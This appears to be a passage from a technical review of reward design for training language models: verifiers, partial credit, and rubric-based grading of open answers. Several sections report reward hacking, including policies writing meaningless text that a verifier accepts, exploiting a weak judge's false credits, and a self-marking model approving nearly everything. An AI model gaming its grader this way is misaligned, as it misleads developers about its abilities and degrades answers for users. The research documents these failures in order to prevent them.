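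Li and colleagues didn't test CompassVerifier, another small trained verifier. *CompassVerifier* describes a model for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions that can handle answers with several parts and flag invalid responses. Flagging them could help against reward hacking, if it works on responses from a policy that has learned to avoid being flagged. *SCI-Verifier* covers scientific answers, and its model, like general-verifier, reasons before giving a verdict.

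### Combining a rule and a model

Rules rarely accept wrong answers, but models recognise more of the correct ones, so many developers use both. In the simplest design, which TinyV uses, the model rechecks only the responses that the rule rejected. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of Huang and colleagues' mathematics datasets, *Math-Verify* alone had a recall of 87.7%. Adding xVerify raised recall to 95.8% and adding general-verifier raised it to 97.6%, while precision stayed at 98% or more.

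Adding a model to the rule also helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rule alone and with the rule plus DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not trained as a verifier. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with the rule alone and 57.3 with the combination, which added about 26% to the training time. On general science questions, where the rule rejects more than half of the correct answers, training with the rule alone gave a score of 41.4, and adding general-verifier gave 45.0.

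In this design, the model can override the rule, but it can't in HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. HERO uses the rule's result to set a range for the reward, and a reward model's score to decide where in that range a response falls. For example, responses that the rule accepts might get between 0.9 and 1.1, and those it rejects between −0.1 and 0.1. Within each range, the highest-scoring response in the group gets the top value and the lowest-scoring gets the bottom one. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, since these tend to be difficult.

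Suppose the rule accepts 3 of 8 responses. A rejected response with a perfect score from the reward model still earns only 0.1, so exploiting the reward model earns much less than getting the answer right. When the rule rejects all 8, the reward model's scores still rank them, so the policy can learn something from a question that would otherwise give no signal.

HERO has two weaknesses. First, the rule's false negatives remain, because a correct response that the rule rejects can never outrank one that the rule accepts. Second, the narrow range gives no protection when all 8 responses fail. In those groups, the reward model alone determines what the policy learns, and if the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, a spread from −0.1 to 0.1 has the same effect as a spread from −1 to 1. Tao and colleagues still found that HERO did better than either the rule or the reward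 model alone.

### False positives and reward hacking

Cai and colleagues report a false positive rate of 33.6% for one model judge, close to the estimate for general-verifier above, while their rule checker accepted no wrong answers. At the judge's rate, wrong answers can easily outnumber correct ones among the rewarded responses. If a policy gets a question right 20% of the time, 100 responses include 80 wrong ones, and the judge accepts about 27 of those, along with at most 20 correct ones. The policy can still improve on average, but the danger is that the accepted wrong answers share a feature that it can learn.

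Huang and colleagues observed this with a verifier they made by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples. Fine-tuning improved the model by ordinary measures, raising its average recall on responses that the rule had rejected from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used it alongside the rule in training, and had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint as an independent check.

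For about 450 steps, the verifier's rewards tracked GPT-4o's verdicts. Then the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o marked far fewer answers correct, because the policy had stopped answering the questions and was writing meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The policy's best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 for the rule alone, and its accuracy later collapsed. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on general science, where the policy's best score (35.9) was below its starting point (36.4).

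The version without fine-tuning, which was less accurate, caused no such collapse. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training. The fixed set contains the mistakes that ordinary models make, but training pushes a policy towards the mistakes that the verifier misses.

Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers directly on 471 problems with 13 kinds of text that contained no real answer. The main results, for six of these kinds, were:

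- general-verifier accepted between 4% and 29%, depending on the kind of text.
- The fine-tuned verifier from the failed run accepted between 11% and 35%.
- The version without fine-tuning accepted between 5% and 26%.
- The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted at most 1.1%.

Larger models usually accepted fewer answers that they should have rejected, but not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of each of the six kinds, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted up to 38% of one kind.

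So the model without fine-tuning was easy to fool, even though the policy never exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their 7B policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a training run without reward hacking is weak evidence that the verifier is safe to use with a stronger policy.

They recommend verifiers like xVerify that give a verdict without reasoning first, because misleading text can steer the reasoning. In a training run with xVerify and the rule, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's verdicts stayed below 0.004, and accuracy on a set of competition problems was still rising at step 550. This result is encouraging but comes from only one run. xVerify also had about twice as many training examples as the verifier that failed, from a much wider range of models and questions, so its robustness may come from its training data rather than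 from skipping the reasoning.

Su and colleagues' verifier also gives a direct verdict, but it reads only one line, which leaves less room for misleading text. Huang and colleagues didn't test this verifier. The policy trained with it kept improving on ExamQA up to 100,000 questions, but that doesn't rule out reward hacking. The verifier's teacher marked the test, so text that fooled both models would have counted as progress. The gains on outside benchmarks make a complete collapse unlikely in the runs with 30,000 questions. Su and colleagues report no outside benchmarks or check by a second judge for the longer run.

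## How are answers with several parts scored?

The simplest rule passes a response only if every part is right, but on hard questions a policy may then almost never earn a reward. The usual alternative is to score each part and average the results. The policy can then learn from nearly every question, but it can also learn to get only the easy parts right. In experiments, partial credit works better in some settings and all-or-nothing marking in others.

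### Why all-or-nothing marking starves training

Suppose a question has four independent parts and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.4. The chance that a response is fully right is $0.4^4 = 0.0256$, or about 2.6%. The chance that a group of 8 contains no fully right response is

$$(1 - 0.0256)^8 \approx 0.81.$$

In about 81% of groups, every response scores 0, so these groups provide no training signal for GRPO, even though the average response gets 1.6 of the 4 parts right.

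If the reward is instead the average of the part scores, the mean reward rises from 0.026 to 0.4, and only about one group in 2,500 has eight equal rewards. A typical group might have one response with no parts right, three with one, three with two, and one with three. Its mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the best response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the worst gets −1.73.

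Averaging the parts' scores makes each update noisier, because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response. The best response's advantage of +1.73 also strengthens the part it got wrong. This should roughly even out over many groups, since wrong answers to that part will appear more often in low-scoring responses.

### StructVRM's score for each part

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StructVRM*, describe a ByteDance system that trains a model on exam questions with images and rewards it for each part it gets right. They sort the questions into three types:

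- *Verifiable* questions have predictable answers, such as option letters. A rule gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
- *Hard-to-verify* questions have structured answers that can be partly right, such as several blanks.
- *Non-verifiable* questions need a judgement about whether two answers mean the same thing. Despite the name, they still have reference answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that 62.88% of the questions in the exam data they analysed were verifiable. That is close to Su and colleagues' 60.3%, but neither team gives a sample size.

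A model verifier marks the hard-to-verify and non-verifiable questions. It reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a list of marks, each 0 or 1, grouped by sub-question. If the first sub-question has one blank, answered correctly, and the second has three blanks, all answered wrongly, the list is [[1], [0, 0, 0]].

The last step turns this list into one reward, and the paper has two formulas for it. One averages the marks within each sub-question and then averages the sub-questions, which gives 0.5 here. The other averages the marks across all the blanks, which gives 0.25. The two are guaranteed to give the same reward only when every sub-question has the same number of blanks. The difference could be large for long answer forms like those in *JFinBench*.

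To train the verifier, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from several models and had a large language model mark each part, looking only at final answers. Filtering left over 200,000 examples. On a separate set, the verifier agreed with human experts 96.83% of the time. If that figure applies to single parts and the errors are independent, the verifier marks all four parts of a four-part answer correctly about 88% of the time. Wrongly rejecting one part of a perfect four-part response would reduce its reward by a quarter under averaging, and to zero under all-or-nothing marking.

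The policy was first trained on about 51,000 worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on a set that included over 100,000 harder problems. The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Equal rewards within a group therefore don't automatically cancel, but a long run of zeros still gives no information about which failed attempts were better.

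The full system scored 79.23 on STEM-Bench, the team's own test of difficult science and mathematics questions. It scored 76.66 without StructVRM and 75.47 without reinforcement learning. About 2.1 of the 2.6 points that StructVRM added came from free-form questions, where this kind of verifier should help.

Zhang and colleagues don't say what reward replaced StructVRM in the comparison, so the 2.6 points may not measure the value of partial credit. If they used a single pass-or-fail verdict from an equally good verifier, partial credit is a fair explanation for the gain. If they used string matching, or dropped the questions that a rule can't check, much of the gain may come from recognising more correct answers. The system ranked first on six of twelve public benchmarks against models from 2025 such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored between 0 and 5.3 points higher than the team's own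 baseline, but those gains don't isolate the effect of partial credit either.

### When one part depends on another

Averaging treats the parts as separate questions, but exam parts often build on each other. Suppose that 20 cm³ of sulfuric acid at 0.1 moles per litre neutralises 25 cm³ of sodium hydroxide solution. A chemistry paper might ask for:

1. the moles of acid (0.002)
2. the moles of sodium hydroxide that react with each mole of acid (2)
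3. the moles of sodium hydroxide (0.004)
4. its concentration in moles per litre (0.16)

A student who forgets to double in part 3 writes 0.002, divides correctly by the volume, and gets 0.08 in part 4. Checking each part against the reference answers gives marks of 1, 1, 0, 0, so the student loses two marks for one mistake.

Exam boards try to avoid this. AQA, an English exam board, tells its examiners to penalise an error in a structured question only once. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* describes the usual remedy, "error carried forward", which allows marks for later working that is correct given the earlier mistake. Pearson (2025) includes the same principle in a chemistry mark scheme. Under this rule the student gets 1,1,0,1.

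AQA expects to use the allowance mostly in calculations and asks question writers to minimise the need for it. A program could also apply it to calculations if the dataset stored a formula for part 4 and the checker inserted the student's own answer to part 3. StructVRM's verifier compares each final answer with the reference, so it would presumably give the 0.08 no credit. In training, carrying errors forward would reward sound method, but a policy might exploit it by learning to answer 0 in part 3, which makes part 4 trivial.

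Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, use a much harsher rule, which credits only the correct parts before the first wrong one, so marks of 1,1,0,1 become 1,1,0,0. They argue that crediting parts after a failure could give the policy a shortcut to reward.

The two rules deal with different responses:

| Response to the chemistry question | Plain comparison | Error carried forward | Unbroken run |
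|---|---|---|---|
| Part 3 is wrong, and part 4 follows from it (0.08) | 1,1,0,0 | 1,1,0,1 | 1,1,0,0 |
| Part 3 is wrong, but part 4 matches the reference (0.16) | 1,1,0,1 | Depends on the working | 1,1,0,0 |

Carrying errors forward rewards each correct step, even if it started from a wrong value. Another method is to count only the parts answered correctly before the first mistake. The policy then gets no credit for a later right answer that it may have guessed, but it also gets none for solving part 4 properly if it only miscopied part 3.

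Jiang and colleagues apply their rule to competition problems that originally had one answer. A language model uses the reference solution to write four questions of increasing difficulty, ending with the original problem. In half of each group, the policy answers all four in order, in labelled blocks. In the other half, it gets only the original problem, because that is what it will get in a test.

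The algorithm also avoids giving the whole response a single advantage. For the responses to all four questions, it compares rewards separately for each part and applies the result only to the text of that part. Suppose four responses earn marks of 1,1,1,1; 1,1,0,0; 1,0,0,0; and 0,0,0,0. Three of the four pass part 1, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.58. Two pass part 2, so each failure gets −1. Training therefore encourages the third response's text for part 1 and discourages its text for part 2.

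On five mathematics benchmarks, the results for Qwen3-4B-Base were:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 40.3 |
| Four parts, each credited separately | 41.9 |
| Four parts, only the last credited | 43.9 |
| Four parts, unbroken run credited | 44.2 |

The unbroken-run rule gained 2.3 points over crediting every correct part. But crediting only the last part scored just 0.3 points below the unbroken-run rule, so most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO seems to come from showing the policy the intermediate questions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that effective training needs both separate credit for each part and their correction, but the 0.3-point difference is weak evidence that separate credit is needed.

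The rule also has a drawback when parts are independent. In the earlier example, the policy would earn credit for part 4 only when all four parts were right, so it would be rewarded for part 4 as rarely as under all-or-nothing marking. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that one ambiguous or badly written part can block credit for everything after it.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) does nearly the opposite. It gives full credit for an intermediate point once the model has reached the later points that depend on it, so scores of 1,1,0,1 become 1,1,1,1 when the model reaches the final answer. This makes sense when the points come from one reference solution, since the model may have found a shortcut, but less sense when an exam explicitly asks for part 3.

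### How partial credit can mislead

Partial credit can reward skipping a hard part. Suppose a policy gets each of three easy parts right 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. If it skips the hard part, its average reward is $3 \times 0.9/4 = 0.675$. If attempting the hard part uses space and lowers its accuracy on each easy part to 88%, the average falls to 0.6725, so training favours skipping. Under all-or-nothing marking, skipping always earns 0 and attempting earns about 0.034 on average.

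In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested this with two instructions that a program could check, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that included both instructions. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the starting probabilities were similar, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues also found exceptions in which the starting probabilities were unequal but the model still quickly learned both instructions under partial credit, even where all-or-nothing training failed.

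Their explanation is that the push towards a response depends on its probability as well as its advantage. Suppose a half-right response has a probability of 0.30 and a reward of 0.5, a fully right one has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The mean reward is 0.16. In their simplified model, the pushes are:

- half right: $0.30 \times (0.5 - 0.16) = 0.102$
- fully right: $0.01 \times (1 - 0.16) = 0.0084$

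The half-right response gets a push 12 times as strong. As it becomes more common, the mean reward approaches 0.5, the updates shrink, and the policy stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the fully right response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes exact updates and a single prompt. In real training with groups of 8 responses, a response with a 1% probability would be missing from 92% of groups, so all-or-nothing marking would be slow too.

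### When the marker makes mistakes

Partial credit has another advantage if a language model does the marking, because averaging several verdicts can cancel some of their errors. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) weigh this advantage against the credit that incomplete responses receive. They define the strict target $S$ as 1 if all $K$ requirements hold and 0 otherwise, and the partial target $\bar{S}$ as the share that hold. The difference, $\bar{S} - S$, is the *relaxation gap*. A response that meets three of four requirements has a gap of 0.75.

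If the verdicts' errors are independent, the average of $K$ verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, which is 1/16 for four parts, compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. Adding parts reduces the noise but not the relaxation gap, so a longer checklist can't fix a reward that gives too much credit for incomplete work.

They tested this by training Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions. One language model wrote a checklist for each prompt, and another marked responses either item by item or with one overall verdict. They evaluated the trained models on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check. Command R7B scored 73.89% before training.

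| Marker | Share of checklist items | One overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20% | 80.80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00% | 85.58% |

Partial scoring helped with the smaller marker but not with the larger one, which fits the idea that averaging matters most when single verdicts are noisy. However, this result doesn't directly compare strict and partial credit, because asking for an overall verdict changed the question put to the marker as well as the reward. On responses that met every rule, the smaller marker's overall verdict was positive only 48% of the time, while its item verdicts had a recall of 87%. A cleaner test would score the same item verdicts in both ways, once by averaging them and once by giving a pass only if all were positive.

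Soft-SVeRL is a version in which the model being trained marks its own responses. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps because it learned to approve nearly everything. Adding labelled marking examples and a penalty for approving items in failed responses prevented this, and the best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

### Making some parts essential

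Points from easy items can also make up for missing an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this in medical advice, using Qwen3-4B trained with a weighted sum of checklist items as its reward. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, mostly about whether the answer made the right decision, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

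The reward had made this likely before training began. Deleting the key recommendation from an answer lowered its reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. Grouping the same items, and counting a group only if the answer met every item in it, recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The damage varied by subject. In creative writing, language models comparing the answers preferred those from the trained policy.

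*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter remedy, in which some criteria are labeled essential and an answer that fails any of them gets a reward of 0. In an exam question, the developer could make the hard part essential, so that any answer that skipped it would get 0. But if the policy gets that part right only 5% of the time, then in about 66% of groups of 8, every answer would again get 0.

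Dash and colleagues use a gentler compromise in the self-marking version. A fully right response gets 1, and any other gets its share of correct items multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a response with three of four parts right gets 0.375, so getting the last part right adds 0.625 instead of 0.25. Partly right responses can still get different rewards, so most groups remain useful for training. According to Shang and colleagues' analysis, the policy could still stall at three parts if it almost never gets all four right.

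## How are essays and other open answers graded?

Most training methods for open answers give a language model a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and ask it which criteria each response meets. Even cheap models mark short exam answers consistently when they have an official answer to compare against. The marks become less reliable once they are used for training, because the model being trained learns to write responses that a weak grader wrongly credits. A strong grader makes fewer of these mistakes, but the trained model's answers can still meet more criteria while getting worse in other ways. Rubrics work best for checking whether an answer made a particular point, and there is little evidence that they can be used to distinguish good essays from mediocre ones.

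### How well do people agree?

A mathematics question has a correct answer, so a checker's verdict can be right or wrong. An essay question has no such answer, so the best available standard is the mark people would give the essay, and people often disagree.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three leading models with human graders on medical and science criteria. The models reached a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, which the researchers place within the range of agreement between human graders on two sets of professional rubrics. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each verdict, "met" and "not met", and averages the two results. If graders consider half of the criteria met and disagreements go both ways equally, a score of 80 means that the model and the human graders disagree on one criterion in five,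 which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. In Huang and colleagues' test, the kappa between people and GPT-4o on short mathematics and science answers was 0.93.

These criteria are narrow yes-or-no questions. People probably agree even less about an essay's overall quality, because each reader can weigh style, evidence and argument differently.

Suppose we treat one human grader as correct and use another as the checker. In the one-in-five case, the checker credits 20% of the unmet criteria and rejects 20% of the met ones, so $J$ is 0.6. A policy can still learn from this checker if the errors are random. But we can't say which grader was right, and a model judge that agreed with one of them 95% of the time might just have learned that grader's habits. A "correct" reward for an essay is therefore at best the average view of several competent graders, and a small difference in reward between two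 decent essays probably means very little.

### From criteria to a reward

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall mark, an analytic rubric marks qualities such as accuracy and structure separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. The atomic kind is the easiest to turn into a reward. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and the judge's verdict $g_k$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, a common formula is

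$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k > 0} w_k}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of all criteria that the response meets. The denominator is the sum of all positive weights, which is the most that any response can earn. Criteria with negative weights describe mistakes, so a response that meets one loses points.

For example, a history question might ask why many Germans resented the Treaty of Versailles, and a student might write: "The treaty of 1918 made Germany take the blame for the war. Germany also had to pay reparations, which many people believed would ruin the country." The treaty dates from 1919, not 1918.

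| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the treaty blamed Germany for the war | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains why reparations caused resentment | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions lost territory or limits on the army | 3 | No | 0 |
| Gives the wrong year for the treaty | −2 | Yes | −2 |

The answer earns 5 of 10 possible points, so its reward is 0.5.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They add points for avoiding each mistake instead of subtracting points for making it, and divide by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. The same answer then gets 7/12, or about 0.58, and a blank page gets 2/12 for not misdating the treaty. This makes no difference under GRPO, because their reward is the earlier one multiplied by 10/12, plus 2/12, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes.

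The weights can change which answer scores higher. An answer that covers only the blame, with the right year, scores 0.4, which is less than the answer above. If the penalty for the wrong year were 5 points instead of 2, the answer above would drop to 0.2 and score lower. The question doesn't specify which order is right, so whoever sets the weights makes part of the judgement that an examiner would otherwise make.

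*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues (2025), is an early and much-cited version of this approach. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, group it with methods in which a powerful language model writes a fixed rubric for each question and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They object that the judge marks each response separately, so it has to apply the same standard across questions, criteria and calls. GRPO removes part of this problem because it compares responses only within a question, but the judge can still apply a criterion differently in two calls about the same question.

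### Can a cheap model do the marking?

In the experiment on 24 questions from Taiwan's national exams, Lin tested whether applying a rubric requires a capable model. A leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already extracted the questions, official answers and criteria from the exam boards' documents. Six cheaper configurations then did the rest. They were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies).

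Each configuration answered all 24 questions. As basic checks on the marking, Lin added a blank answer sheet and one containing the official answers. The same six configurations then each marked all eight sheets three times, giving $8 \times 6 \times 3 \times 24 = 3{,}456$ verdicts. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks on the 16 questions that had them.

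Lin then divided the variance in the scores by source:

- 95.6% came from which answer the judge was marking.
- 0.2% came from which judge was marking it.
- 4.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers.

Higher effort helped when writing answers but not when marking them. Luna's answers scored 0.790 at low effort and 0.934 at high effort, while raising the judges' effort changed their marks by less than 0.01 on average. Six configurations of two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also marked every sheet once and gave nearly the same scores.

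The 95.6% is less impressive for training than it sounds, because it appears to cover all the answers to all the questions. Some of the variance therefore comes from some questions being harder than others, and GRPO ignores differences between questions. When a judge in Lin's experiment marked the same answer again, its marks had a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 0.08 for Luna at low effort. That hardly matters if one response deserves 0.9 and another 0.4. But if all 8 responses deserve about 0.9, most of the differences between their marks are noise, which GRPO amplifies.

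Lin also tested which part of the rubric matters by having the same judges mark the answers to 12 of the questions again with less guidance. The table shows the judges' reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges.

| What the judge could consult | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
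| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and raised the average mark by 0.074. Grading did not get worse on a mathematics question and one civics question, apparently because the judges could work out the answers themselves. On questions where only the official answer could show which responses were right, the gap in marks between strong and weak answers shrank to about a third of its original size.

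The result doesn't show that criteria are useless, because it mostly concerns factual questions, for which a good official answer already contains the points that the criteria list. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to grade against. Only five of the 12 had answers different enough to show whether judges could still tell them apart.

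The experiment is least informative about essays. The six configurations' essays scored within 0.04 of one another regardless of the guidance, even with a 26-level marking scale. Lin points out that the essays may have been equally good, or that the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Human markers could settle this, but none took part, so the experiment measures consistency between models and not whether an examiner would agree with them.

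Lin found no sign that the judges favoured longer answers. Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, but the two models' average marks were almost the same. This is encouraging, although neither model had been trained on these judges' marks.

### When a policy trains on the judge's verdicts

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effects of that practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, in the other. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the Qwen model's responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

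Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% |
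| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the weak judge, about two-thirds or more of the new credits were wrong by the end. With the strong judge, that share stayed fairly flat. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced almost the same rise on medical questions with the weak judge.

Some of these rejections would happen even if the policy learned nothing about the judge. Suppose a policy meets 60 more criteria between two checks, and the judge wrongly credits another 40 by chance. Then 40% of the new credits are wrong. That share would rise if real improvements became rarer while chance errors continued. But chance errors shouldn't keep raising the reward, because old ones would disappear about as often as new ones appeared. The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so the policy was probably learning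 what the judge would wrongly accept.

Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause, and three kinds of mistake turned out to be about equally common. The history rubric can illustrate them:

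- **Partial answers (36.0%).** The criterion requires an explanation of why reparations caused resentment, and the judge credits an answer that only mentions reparations.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer says that Germans felt humiliated, and the judge assumes that this refers to the blame for the war.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer discusses the cost of fighting the war, and the judge accepts it as a point about reparations.

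The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that some of the mistakes come from how people or models write the criteria. A developer could split a criterion that requires two things into two criteria, which should reduce the first kind of mistake, but an answer would then get points for mentioning reparations without explaining anything.

Running three models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is still learning to follow the rubric. It followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. But it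 can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

### Was the point made, or is the essay good?

A bad rubric can be as harmful as a bad judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

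On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The overall loss was more than twice as large with the weak judge. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was on accuracy checks or things to avoid. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Responses also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This fits the losses that *Scoring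 Higher, Answering Worse* measured in medical advice.

The evidence is limited because only models judged the comparison without a rubric, and each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the balance of a rubric prevents the problem. But model judges often favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones here more convincing. The rising HealthBench score isn't strong evidence to the contrary, since about three-quarters of that test's weight is also on things to include.

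The history question has the same weakness. A list reading "blame for the war, ruinous reparations that made people angry, lost land, a small army" would earn all 10 points. A thoughtful essay arguing that the blame mattered more than the money would earn only 7 if it never mentioned the army. The rubric can be used to check whether an answer mentions the army, but not to identify the better argument. The developer could add a criterion such as "makes a convincing argument", but the judge would then have to make the same kind of overall judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

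### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the policy improves. If all 8 responses in a group state that the treaty blamed Germany, that criterion adds 4 points to each and so has no effect on training.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion when every response in a group gets full marks on it. A language model compares the responses and writes a new criterion about a difference that the rest of the rubric doesn't cover. The judge then scores the same responses again before the policy is updated. Criteria that every response fails stay in the rubric, because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

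One test of this used scripts for short videos. In one group, all eight scripts contained every requested element. The replacement criterion was whether the plot explained its events, and one script's score dropped to zero because it explained a ghost as a "fear of failure" and left the supernatural events unexplained.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.66 |
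| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| Fixed rubric shared by all requests of one type | 72.81 |
| Changing rubric, new criteria describe good qualities | 73.96 |
| Changing rubric, new criteria describe flaws | 75.80 |

The main reported gain is 3.82 points over the fixed rubric for each request, or 2.99 points over the better of the two fixed rubrics. The criteria about flaws worked best, which makes sense if ordinary rubrics put too little weight on what to avoid. But changing the rubric doesn't always help. Two earlier methods that also revise rubrics during training scored slightly below the corresponding fixed rubrics after the researchers adapted them to this task.

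GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and scored the test, so the scores could favour models trained on its criteria. A small human comparison suggests that the gain is real. Across 60 pairs of scripts, people preferred the script from the model trained with the changing rubric in 38 pairs and the script from the model trained with the fixed rubric in 13, and had no clear preference in nine. However, the raters were computer science students, and a video script is quite different from an exam essay.

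In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write grading criteria as well as answers. For each question, the model writes eight responses, reads them, and proposes four sets of new criteria. A set earns a higher reward if its criteria are valid, distinguish between the responses, and produce scores that agree with those from the other sets. A frozen copy of the original model decides which criteria are valid, and another frozen model applies them to the responses.

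Averaged over five tests of medical, writing and science answers, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 56.28, compared with 53.19 for the best alternative of the same size. With 14 billion parameters, the scores were 61.13 and 59.07. In an audit of the criteria for 20 medical questions, people judged 5% invalid with the validity check and 39% without it. Without the check, the policy's score on one medical test fell below that of the untrained model.

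Agreement between sets of criteria is a weaker safeguard, because the same policy writes all of them and can repeat the same mistake in all four. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. In a human comparison on 50 medical questions, people preferred the new policy's answer for 42% and the alternative's for 28%, and considered the rest equal. They liked the new policy's answers mainly for concision and relevance, but more often preferred the alternative's for completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues saw roughly the opposite change, perhaps partly because Guan and colleagues deduct points for very long answers.

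### Leaving some criteria to a program

A rubric for an open answer can still contain criteria that a rule can check. In the history example, a program could compare the year in the answer with 1919 and leave the explanation of reparations to the judge.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a system that does this for questions about images. For each criterion that a program can check, a language model copies the relevant value from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model never receives the correct value, because it might copy that instead. A program could check about 61% of the criteria used to train the marking model.

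To test the system, the researchers wrote 1,000 faulty responses, some with no final answer and some designed to fool the marker. The table shows how often each version gave undeserved credit.

| Version | No final answer | Designed to fool the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Program, correct value hidden | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Program, with the correct value and the image shown to the model | 15.7% | 22.4% |
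| No program | 15.1% | 21.2% |

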